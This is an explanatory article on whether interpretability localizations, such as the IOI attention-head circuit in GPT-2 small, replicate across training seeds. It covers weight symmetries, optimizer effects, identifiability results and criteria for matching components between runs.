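# Do Localizations in Network Weights Replicate Across Random Seeds and Training Runs?

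## What a localization claims, and what a new training run changes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps, each meant to slightly improve the network's output on a batch of examples. No engineer decides which weights will do which job, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, have to find out afterwards. They often report their findings as localizations, which are claims that a specific part of a network's weights, such as certain neurons or a few attention heads, carries a given capability.

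Most localizations are based on a single trained network. Retraining the same design on the same data from different random starting values usually produces a network with different weights that performs about as well. Researchers rarely check whether the old location means anything in the new network, as Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*.

One well-known localization is for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of predicting a sentence's indirect object. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent language model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, does this. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of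 these sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their main measure was the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. They attributed most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and gave the location of each.

### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

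A neuron is the simplest unit to which anyone assigns a capability. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves at a particular orientation. When the weights connecting an earlier curve detector to such a neuron are laid out as a grid, the positive ones form a curve. This is about as direct as a localization gets, because one can see what the neuron detects by looking at its weights.

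GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting values and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to it by adding the layer's output. Attention layers, each made up of several attention heads working in parallel, alternate with layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers.

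An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. Its query and key weight matrices determine its attention pattern, which is how much it draws on each earlier token. Its value and output matrices determine what it copies. The head's output at token i is W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j, where x_j is the stream at token j, A_ij is the share of attention that token i gives to token j, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. The outputs of all heads in a layer are added together.

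GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each. Both are numbered from zero, so 9.6 means layer 9, head 6. Wang and colleagues used these indices to describe the IOI mechanism as a short procedure. Some heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John". Three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which Wang and colleagues named the Name Mover Heads, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two other heads (10.7 and 11.10) make the right answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

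### Ablation, patching, circuits and masks

Evidence for a localization comes mostly from interfering with the network. In an ablation, the researcher removes or overwrites a component's output and checks what the network can no longer do. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set the output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the component's average output as a constant. So the researchers used the component's mean output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who while preserving the sentence's grammar.

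Patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and replaces a component's activity on one with its activity on the other, to test what information the component carries. Wang and colleagues developed a variant, path patching, that alters only the direct route from one component to another. They applied it to the route from each head to the output and identified a handful of heads in the last layers. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 made the logit difference fall sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 made it rise.

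The two methods can disagree. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They called eight of these other heads Backup Name Mover Heads. Someone who had run only that ablation might have concluded that the Name Mover Heads hardly matter.

A circuit is a small set of connected components that carry out a task together. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the ability remains. The 26 attention heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, but this test left the MLP layers intact, so the claim concerns only attention heads.

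Researchers can also localize a capability to individual weights, using a mask. A mask is a list with one entry per weight, 1 to keep the weight and 0 to set it to zero. The researcher searches for a mask that keeps few weights and preserves the capability. A mask over all of GPT-2 small has about 124 million entries, while specifying a circuit by its attention heads takes only 144, one for each head in the network.

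### What the seed controls

A run is one complete training of a network, from starting weights to final weights. Computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from an initial number, the seed, so the seed determines the random choices in a run. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the usual ones: the starting weights, the shuffling of the training data, random alterations of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout produced the backup heads, since it favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

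What a new seed changes depends on the training program. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained language models of five sizes with new seeds, which set both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Their software shuffled documents before packing them into training sequences, so a new seed changed the content of the sequences as well as their order, although the underlying text was the same.

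Fixing the seed does not control all the randomness in a training run. Many graphics-chip libraries run low-level operations in a slightly unpredictable order to gain speed, and this behavior can be turned off but not seeded. The effect on a single operation is tiny, but small differences grow over a whole run. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment in which two image classifiers were trained with the same seeds, but with one starting weight changed slightly. After a short training, the two networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions. In longer trainings, changing only the starting weights gave almost the same spread of results as changing every source of randomness together (a standard deviation of 0.158% against 0.160%). These experiments measured outputs, so they don't show how far the internal locations moved. But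 they are evidence against the idea that a run with the same data order and new starting weights is only a mild variation on the old one.

Repeating a network's fine-tuning is a much smaller change. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained checkpoint (the saved weights of a network after its long general training) further for a narrower purpose. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), the seeds controlled only the starting weights of a new final layer and the order of the fine-tuning data. All other weights started at the same values in every trial.

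Suppose someone fine-tunes GPT-2 small twice and finds the name-copying heads at 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 both times. Both networks inherited those working heads from the same checkpoint. The agreement is evidence that fine-tuning left them in place, which can be useful to know, but it is no evidence that a new pretraining run would put name-copying heads there, or produce them at all, because testing that requires a second full run.

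### What to look for in run B

Run A is the network with the known localization. Run B has the same architecture and training data but a different seed. If a capability is found at a particular place in run A, what should we expect to find in run B?

Searching inside run B makes sense only if run B has the capability, and similar benchmark scores don't guarantee that it does. In the models of van der Wal and colleagues, accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For IOI, the researcher would therefore measure run B on the same test sentences before repeating the search for heads.

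There is little reason to expect replication in the most literal sense, with heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copying names in run B too. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary in the standard transformer, because of symmetries that allow different weights to compute the same function. Even if run B reproduced the mechanism with exactly two name-copying heads in layer 9 and one in layer 10, there would be 66 possible pairs of positions in layer 9 and 12 possible positions in layer 10, so the three heads would occupy their original positions in only one of 792 runs on average. Comparing heads by index would therefore nearly always record a failure even though the mechanism had replicated.

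A more sensible prediction is that some heads in run B do the same job. They should attend to the remaining name and copy it, depend on other heads that mark the repeated name, and probably sit late in the network. This prediction can fail in several ways. The copying heads might sit at a different depth. Their number might change. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found that two heads were enough to carry the answer in retrained models of this architecture, where GPT-2 small needed three. Or run B might spread the work over so many components that no small set accounts for the behavior. How much of this variation still counts as "the same place" is partly a matter of definition, which researchers have to settle before they compare the runs.

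Whether a localization replicates determines how broadly the original finding applies. If name-copying heads appear in run after run, the localization probably reflects the architecture and the training data, and researchers can apply it to networks nobody has yet examined. Olah and colleagues proposed a general hypothesis, called universality, that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. They wrote that if it held in its strongest form, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features", and that if it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Their evidence was a couple of low-level features that recurred in several image networks, and they called it anecdotal.

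The finding may also be true only of run A, in which case it is still useful to anyone who works with that network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), for example, uses the published IOI heads of GPT-2 small as a test case and treats each head's role as already established. This is reasonable because the weights are the same ones that Wang and colleagues examined. Problems arise when someone treats such a finding as a fact about the task or the subject matter. In a medical example from Bali and colleagues, a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease may look like an account of the disease, but it may have no bearing on the biology if other seeds yield different circuits.

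A localization may depend heavily on the method used to find it. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. The simpler circuit did at least as well on the basic test of preserved ability. Its logit difference was 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. Only further ablations, applied to both the circuit and the full model, distinguished the two circuits, and a deliberate search for damaging ablations exposed large gaps in both. Two careful researchers could therefore report different sets of heads for the same ability in the same network. If they had studied different training runs, their disagreement would have looked like an effect of the seed.

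## Why the same function can sit in different weights

Two networks can compute exactly the same function even if every weight differs between them. A network with one input, x, one output and two ReLU neurons is enough to show this. Each neuron has an input weight ("in"), a bias and an output weight ("out"). It contributes out · relu(in · x + bias) to the output, where relu(t) equals t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the two contributions.

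| | Neuron 1 (in, bias, out) | Neuron 2 (in, bias, out) |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 3 |
| Network B | 6, −6, 0.5 | 4, 0, 0.5 |

Network A computes relu(2x) + 3·relu(x − 1). Its output is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 2 between x = 0 and x = 1, and rises with slope 5 after that. Network B computes 0.5·relu(6x − 6) + 0.5·relu(4x). Its first term equals 3·relu(x − 1) and its second equals relu(2x), so the two networks give the same output for every input, even though all six weights and biases differ when compared position by position.

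Suppose a researcher wants to know which neuron in network A produces the bend at x = 1. Deleting neuron 2 removes that bend and leaves the one at x = 0, so neuron 2 produces it. Deleting neuron 2 in network B removes the bend at x = 0 instead. At x = 0.5, where both intact networks output 1, network A still outputs 1 after the deletion and network B outputs 0. The localization fails to replicate by index, although neuron 1 in network B does exactly the same job as neuron 2 in network A.

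To turn A into B, swap the neurons, then multiply each neuron's input weight and bias by a positive number and divide its output weight by the same number (2 for the neuron that bends at 0, 6 for the neuron that bends at 1). Neither step changes where a neuron bends the line (−bias/in) or how much the slope changes there (in · out). In both networks, one neuron bends the line at 0 and adds 2 to the slope, and the other bends it at 1 and adds 3. A comparison between runs has to use quantities that these steps leave unchanged.

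### The symmetries of a transformer

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function exactly the same. The simplest reorders the neurons in a layer. Let W₁ hold the layer's input weights, with one row per neuron, b₁ its biases, and W₂ its output weights, with one column per neuron. For any permutation matrix P, replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁, and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ puts the same neurons in a different order.

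Rescaling works only for ReLU and a few similar functions. It relies on the identity relu(λt) = λ·relu(t), which holds for every positive λ. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, write reordering and rescaling together, for a network of any depth, as W′_ℓ = Π_ℓ Λ_ℓ W_ℓ Λ_{ℓ−1}⁻¹ Π_{ℓ−1}⁻¹. Here W_ℓ is the weight matrix of layer ℓ, Π_ℓ reorders that layer's neurons, and Λ_ℓ is a diagonal matrix with one positive factor per neuron. Rescaling doesn't change the product of the weights along a path from input to output, because the λ on a neuron's incoming weight cancels the 1/λ on its outgoing weight. GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function, GELU, for which the identity fails. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, classify a GELU layer as having only the reordering symmetry.

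The order of the attention heads in a layer doesn't matter either, because their outputs are added together. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small can be arranged in 12! = 479,001,600 orders, which gives about 10¹⁰⁴ arrangements across all 12 layers. Each head's query, key, value and output matrices must move together.

There is much more freedom inside a head. The score that determines how much token i attends to token j is, up to a constant divisor, (W_Q x_i)ᵀ(W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. In GPT-2 small, the stream vector x has 768 entries, and the query and key vectors have 64 each. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, replacing W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves every score unchanged, because the two changes cancel in the product W_Qᵀ W_K. In the simplest case, this doubles every query weight and halves every key weight. More generally, it mixes the 64 rows of each matrix,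 which expresses the queries and keys in a new basis.

Values and outputs have the same freedom, with a second invertible matrix N: W_V → NW_V and W_O → W_O N⁻¹. Each of M and N has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free numbers. Over 144 heads, that makes about 1.18 million independent directions in which the weights of GPT-2 small can move without any effect on its output. (The biases have to move with them.)

How a model encodes word order affects this freedom. GPT-2 adds position information to each token's vector before the first layer, so the algebra above still holds. Many newer models instead use rotary positions, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position. A rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens then sits between W_Qᵀ and W_K, and M cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence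 in Attention* that M can then only rotate and scale each of the 32 pairs of query coordinates separately, using a block of the form [a −b; b a]. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or 64 in all instead of 4,096. The value and output matrices still allow the full 4,096.

The last symmetry rotates the whole residual stream. Let R be an orthogonal 768 × 768 matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ on the right, each read undoes the rotation. The only possible obstacle is the normalization step, which rescales the stream's vector before a layer reads it. RMSNorm, the version in many recent models, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation leaves unchanged. It usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which we must first fold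 into the next weight matrix.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries. This singles out one direction in the stream, so GPT-2 as stored lacks the full rotation symmetry. But Theus and colleagues show how to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm with a linear step before and after it, and the neighboring weight matrices can absorb both steps. The rewritten GPT-2 computes the same function and has the full symmetry. A rotation R in 768 dimensions has 768 · 767/2 = 294,528 free parameters, and the same R applies to every layer.

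### What can have a counterpart

Reordering moves neurons and heads as whole units, so a head in run A can have a counterpart in run B that attends to the same tokens and copies the same information. Finding it means undoing the reordering, and there are algorithms for that.

By contrast, a single entry of a query matrix can take any value without changing what the head computes, unless its column is entirely zero. The entry in row r and column c of MW_Q is row r of M multiplied by column c of W_Q, so one can pick an invertible M that gives the entry any value, including zero, and adjust the key matrix to compensate. A statement such as "the weight in row 12, column 40 of head 9.6's query matrix is essential" may be true of run A, but it does not describe anything one could look for in run B. A mask over such entries has the same problem. Rotary positions help only a little, because a single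 entry can still take any value. However, each pair of rows rotates at its own speed, so the same pair can be identified in different runs.

The query–key product W_Qᵀ W_K does not depend on M, and the value–output product W_O W_V does not depend on N. Theus and colleagues treat these two products as the canonical description of a head, and researchers should compare them between runs. However, their rows and columns refer to coordinates of the residual stream, and rotating those coordinates by R turns the first product into R W_Qᵀ W_K Rᵀ. Researchers therefore need to put the two runs in common coordinates or compare something that R does not change, such as the product's singular values. They can also multiply by the model's token embeddings E on both sides. The result, Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E, has one entry for each pair of tokens in the vocabulary, and each entry means the same thing in every run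 that uses that vocabulary.

### Why a head's index is a matter of chance

Because of symmetry, a capability could sit at any head of a layer without changing the function. Showing that training is equally likely to put it at each head takes a further argument, which statisticians would call an exchangeability argument. Any premise of that argument can fail while the others hold.

Training programs normally draw the initial weights of all heads in a layer independently from one distribution, so every ordering of the heads is equally likely at the start. For a function's position in one run to be unrelated to its position in another, the two runs must also draw their initial weights independently. Runs that share their starting weights and differ only in data order don't meet this condition, because head 6, for example, begins with the same numbers in both and may develop the same function.

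The architecture must not distinguish heads by number either. GPT-2's doesn't, since the layer adds the heads' outputs. A design that gave each head its own fixed limit on how far back it can attend would distinguish the heads before training began.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, has to treat the heads alike. Swapping heads 3 and 6 before training must give the same network as swapping them after. Plain gradient descent meets this condition. So does Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, because it updates every weight with the same formula, using only that weight's own gradients.

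Finally, the localization method should not depend on index order. A program that always reports the first of several tied heads would create agreement between runs through its tie-breaking rule alone.

Suppose these conditions hold and exactly one of the 12 heads in layer 9 ends up with the capability. Let p_i be the probability that it is head i. Swapping heads i and k in the starting weights gives an equally likely start and swaps them in the trained network too, so p_i = p_k. Each probability is therefore 1/12, and two independent runs agree on the index with probability 12 · (1/12)² = 1/12, or about 8%.

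If two of a layer's twelve heads share the capability, 21 of the 66 pairs of positions share at least one position with the original pair, so chance alone produces some overlap almost a third of the time. If a researcher retrained a model many times and found the capability at the same index far more often than one time in twelve, the first thing to suspect would be that an assumption had failed, for example because the runs shared a starting point.

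Neurons within a layer are exchangeable for the same reasons, but layers are not. The input to layer 9 depends on layers 0 to 8, so swapping layers 3 and 9 would generally change the function. We therefore can't use exchangeability to predict whether a capability's depth is stable from run to run, and have to measure how often it returns to the same layer.

### Adam and the coordinate axes

The premise about the optimizer needs the most care, because Adam preserves some symmetries and breaks others. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's step by the square root of that average. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that this preserves the symmetries under reordering the weights or flipping their signs, because the squared gradients are reordered along with the weights and are the same for either sign. It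 breaks rotation symmetry, because squaring the entries of a vector and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating first and then squaring.

The effect is visible in Adam's first step, which moves every weight by the same distance, against the sign of its gradient. If we ignore the minus sign, a gradient of (3, 1) produces a step in the direction (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again steps in the direction (1, 1). But the original step, rotated by 45 degrees, points along (0, 1.41), so Adam's direction has changed although the problem is the same. Gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient, so its step rotates with the coordinates.

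Singh tested this on two-layer transformers with four heads per layer, which learned addition modulo 47. He trained them in pairs that differed only by a rotation inside each head's query and key matrices, so both networks in a pair began with the same function. Both saw the same data in the same order. With stochastic gradient descent, they kept computing the same function, up to rounding error. With Adam, their outputs already differed after the first step by four orders of magnitude more than those of control pairs whose weights Singh had perturbed by 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, their query–key products, which were identical at the start, differed by 56%, measured as the size of the difference relative to the size of the matrix. The task is artificial, but Singh found that Adam also separated such pairs in networks as wide as GPT-2 small.

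The 1/12 argument still holds, because it needs only reordering. But some of what a symmetry can change does affect training. Under Adam, the arbitrary basis in which a head starts affects what the head learns. Two runs can end up with different query–key products for this reason alone, and their starting functions and data order also differ.

Adam may also make the coordinate axes of the residual stream special. The rotation symmetry implies that no axis should be special, but *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that special axes emerge in practice and cites earlier work that attributes them to Adam. Transformers trained with Adam do seem to benefit from their original axes. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 did significantly worse when Adam worked in randomly rotated coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires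 Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that the loss in transformers was most sensitive to rotations of the value matrices. A ResNet-50, an older image classifier, trained about as well with or without the rotation, so the effect depends on the architecture.

Such axes could make coordinates comparable across runs, since a feature that lines up with one axis in run A might also line up with one axis in run B. But Adam works the same way if the axes are reordered or their signs are flipped. If the same is true of the distribution of starting weights, the feature is as likely to land on coordinate 300 as on coordinate 17, and equally likely to point either way along it. At best, then, a coordinate, like a head, may have a counterpart in another run, but at an unpredictable index.

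### When the function fixes the weights

Because of these symmetries, one function can have many sets of weights. Identifiability theorems address the converse question of whether two networks that compute the same function must have weights related by a known symmetry. A ReLU network's weights are identifiable if every other set of weights that computes the same function can be obtained by reordering and rescaling the neurons. If trained networks were identifiable, any two with the same function would match neuron for neuron, and every localization in one would carry over to the other. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, make the related point that an interpretation of a network's layers means more if no other weights compute the same function.

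The two-neuron example is identifiable because the graph of its output determines both neurons up to order and scale. The graph bends at 0 and 1, where its slope rises by 2 and 3 respectively. It is flat on the far left, so both neurons must switch on as the input increases.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended this reasoning to many inputs and layers. A neuron in the first layer switches on along a flat surface in the space of inputs, and the equation of that surface gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign. A deeper neuron's surface bends where it crosses the surface of a neuron in an earlier layer, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two. If the surfaces of every two connected neurons cross, and a technical assumption about the regions between the surfaces holds, the surfaces determine all the hidden layers up to reordering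 and rescaling, with a vanishingly small set of exceptions. By querying only a network's output, their algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

Other theorems establish which architectures have identifiable weights. Phuong and Lampert proved one for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, covered networks in which no layer is narrower than the input. The broadest result, in Grillo and Montúfar's *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), requires only that the input and hidden layers be at least two units wide. Grillo and Montúfar also showed that the number of independent ways the function can vary is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, since each hidden neuron has one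 scale factor that doesn't affect the function. The two-neuron network has too few inputs for their theorem, but the count works there too. Its six parameters minus two scale factors leave four quantities, which are the positions of the two bends and the two changes of slope.

These are theorems about existence. They guarantee a region of weights that are identifiable and stay so under small changes, but they don't show that training ends up in that region. Outside it, there are further ambiguities:

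- If all the output weights of a neuron are zero, its input weights can be anything.
- Two neurons that bend the function at the same place can share the work in any proportion. The term 3·relu(x − 1) could come from one neuron, or from two neurons that contribute relu(x − 1) and 2·relu(x − 1).
- A neuron that never switches off is just a linear function. This happens, for instance, in a second layer when a neuron's weights and bias are all positive, because the first layer's ReLU outputs are never negative. Two such neurons can mix with each other in infinitely many ways.

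In simulations of untrained networks, Grigsby and colleagues found that the probability of having no such hidden symmetries falls toward 0 as networks get deeper and rises toward 1 as the layers and input get wider. Superfluous neurons can't explain all of the ambiguity, because Grillo and Montúfar constructed networks that need every neuron and still have a continuous family of alternative weights. The general problem is open. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes identifiability as settled for sigmoid and tanh networks, with only partial results for ReLU.

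Tran and colleagues restate a theorem about single attention layers before extending it to rotary positions. Suppose two attention layers compute the same function, all their matrices have full rank, and no two heads within a layer have the same query–key product. Then both layers have the same number of heads, and some reordering of heads together with the matrices M and N turns one layer into the other. The condition on query–key products excludes the attention equivalent of neurons that share a computation. Two heads with identical attention patterns could split their combined output in any proportion. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) constructs a family of such cases, in which the heads' value vectors differ but the layer's function stays the same. So if a network has a spare head, it can compute exactly the same function as another network while using a different number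 of heads for the same task.

None of these results covers a complete language model. According to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), identifiability remains an open problem for deep networks of ordinary, non-linear attention layers. GPT-2 also has layers of GELU neurons between its attention layers, and the ReLU theorems don't apply to them.

### Two real runs compute different functions

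A more basic problem with applying these theorems to training runs is that a symmetry preserves the output exactly for every input. If two runs answer even one question differently, their weights differ by more than a symmetry. Such differences were common in the PolyPythias models of van der Wal and colleagues, where seeds agreed only moderately on multiple-choice answers.

Networks that compute nearly equal functions can have very different weights, even after accounting for symmetries. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues call the property that would rule this out inverse stability, and explain that it fails in general. For any depth and any activation function in practical use, there are networks with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer whose outputs approach those of a network with all its weights at zero, while their own weights grow without limit. No choice of equivalent weights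 prevents this growth. Inverse stability does hold for some shallow networks under a stricter notion of closeness. For deep ReLU networks, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues regarded the question as mostly unexplored.

Limited test data add to the problem, because two networks can agree perfectly on a benchmark and still be arranged differently inside if the benchmark leaves out the inputs where their outputs differ. Suppose every test input for network A is 1 or greater. On that range its output is 5x − 3, and a network with a single working neuron, 5·relu(x − 0.6), matches it perfectly. This network has one bend, at 0.6, and no counterpart for either of A's neurons.

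Experiments so far disagree about how much of the difference between real runs disappears when researchers undo the symmetries. If symmetry were the whole difference, undoing it would make the two sets of weights identical. A weaker test is whether the loss stays low along a straight line between the aligned weights. Tran and colleagues aligned transformers whose attention and feedforward layers they had completely retrained, and found low-loss lines only for small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or large text collections, despite trying many head orders and seeds. Theus and colleagues, whose alignment also rotates the residual stream, report low-loss lines between independently trained GPT-2 models. As Tran and colleagues acknowledge, the failures are hard to interpret because there is generally no way to prove that an alignment is the best possible. The runs may have found solutions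 that differ by more than symmetry, or the search may have missed a better alignment.

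## Deciding what counts as the same place

Two real runs differ by more than a symmetry, so no theorem identifies which head in run B is "the same" as head 9.6 in run A. Researchers have to define sameness themselves, and their definition can determine the result. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family as GPT-2 small, and again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output. But some of those heads did not attend to the two names, which suggested more complex behavior than in GPT-2 small. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites later work as finding that the two models use the same circuit. Both conclusions can be right if they rely on different definitions of sameness.

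The first step of a replication test is therefore to write down a claim about run B, and the observation that would refute it, before looking inside that run.

### A ladder of claims

One can restate the finding about name-copying heads for run B in at least five ways. The table lists them from strict to loose.

| Rung | Claim about run B | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Same index | Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy the remaining name to the output. | Any of these three heads does something else. |
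| Same depth | The name-copying heads are in layers 9 and 10. | The name-copying heads are in other layers. |
| Matched counterpart | A matching rule pairs 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 with three heads, and patching those three lowers the logit difference about as much as in run A. | Patching the three counterparts has little effect, even if other heads copy names. |
| Same role | Some heads attend to the remaining name, copy it and strongly affect the output. | No head meets all three conditions. |
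| Same algorithm | The network detects the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the other name, with whatever components. | Altering the internal signal that marks the repeated name leaves the answer unchanged. |

The claim that a localization recurs at the same index is easy to test, but it will almost certainly fail between independent runs because a head's index within its layer is random. The claim makes more sense for two networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

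A claim about depth needs a stated tolerance. If "late in the network" means the upper half of GPT-2 small, three heads picked at random would all qualify about one time in eight. The chance falls to about one in 240 if it means layers 9 and 10, which together hold 24 of the 144 heads.

The matched-counterpart claim predicts which head in run B will matter, but this is a real prediction only if the matching and the test use different evidence. For example, a researcher could pair heads by their attention patterns on ordinary text and then patch them on IOI sentences. Similar activity alone doesn't show that two features are the same. Olah and colleagues point out that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features. They wanted researchers to characterize several features, show that the same features form in many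 models, and then show that the same weight structure connects them in each.

The original study offers criteria for identifying heads with the same role that do not depend on a head's location in the network. Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, then checked whether that name was among the five tokens this output most favored. The three Name Mover Heads passed this test for more than 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for the average head. A researcher could apply the same cutoff to all 144 heads of run B.

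Whether two runs learned the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description of the algorithm includes. "Output the name that appears only once" merely describes the behavior. Wang and colleagues found that the heads that steer the name movers away from "John" send two signals, one for the name and one for the position where it first occurred. The position signal mattered more. If run B relied on the name alone, it would share the coarse algorithm but not the detailed one.

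Specially built inputs can help distinguish algorithms. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence so that "Mary" was also repeated, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead caused no such problem. If run B still preferred the right name when "Mary" was repeated, it would probably be using a method other than detecting repeats. This evidence is only indirect, since two different algorithms can fail on the same sentences.

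Sun and Toneva developed a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without having to describe it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. Then they compare a variant's internal activity with that of its original and that of the other model. The score is 1 if the variant is closer to its original only half the time, and 0 if it is always closer. On IOI, comparisons within the GPT-2 and Pythia families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, and comparisons between the families averaged 0.13. These models differed in size or family, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of seeds. The test also requires a known circuit for each model, to determine which components are safe to alter. Intermediate scores are hard to interpret, since four hand-written programs that all sorted a list, but in different ways, averaged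 only 0.43 with one another.

These claims are not perfectly nested. A component in run B may match one in run A but sit in a different layer, which satisfies the claim about matched counterparts and violates the one about depth. Run B may also have name-copying heads that determine which name to avoid through a different mechanism, so it replicates the role but not the algorithm.

### Trott's five axes of correspondence

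Trott approaches the problem through neuroscience, where no two brains are identical and researchers compare cells by such properties as gene expression, connections and timing. He proposes five axes along which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another:

- **Functional:** components in both models do the same job. This is the same-role rung.
- **Positional:** they occupy similar places, either absolutely (always layer 3) or relative to the model's depth (halfway up). This covers the same-depth rung. The same-index rung is an extreme case that Trott rejects.
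- **Relational:** they interact with other components in similar ways. For IOI, the name-copying heads would again depend on heads that mark the repeated name. This is part of what the same-algorithm rung requires, and it can also strengthen a match between two heads.
- **Developmental:** they emerge at similar points in training. The ladder has no rung for this, because it concerns when a mechanism forms. The axis matters in practice, since Trott's own measurements of heads that attend to the previous token showed more agreement in when they appear than in where.
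- **Configurational:** they correspond to particular regions or shapes in the space of weights or activity. Trott gives this axis the least detail. In terms of raw weights it would be stricter than the same-index rung, and symmetries make it hopeless unless researchers first put the two networks in common coordinates.

One objection is that function should be enough, and Trott agrees that it is probably the only axis two circuits must share to count as doing the same thing. He values the other axes as further evidence, because two circuits that do the same job and also develop on the same schedule are more convincingly the same circuit. The other axes also show where models diverge, and researchers can then try to trace these divergences to differences in size or training.

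### Strong and weak universality

Olah and colleagues allowed that universality could be partial, with some lessons transferring between models and others having to be learned from scratch for each one. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) split the universality hypothesis in two. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

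If strong universality held for IOI, every similar run would contain heads with the same roles, and a good matching rule would find them. Weak universality predicts agreement only at the loosest level of comparison. Neither version implies that the head with a given role has the same index in every run.

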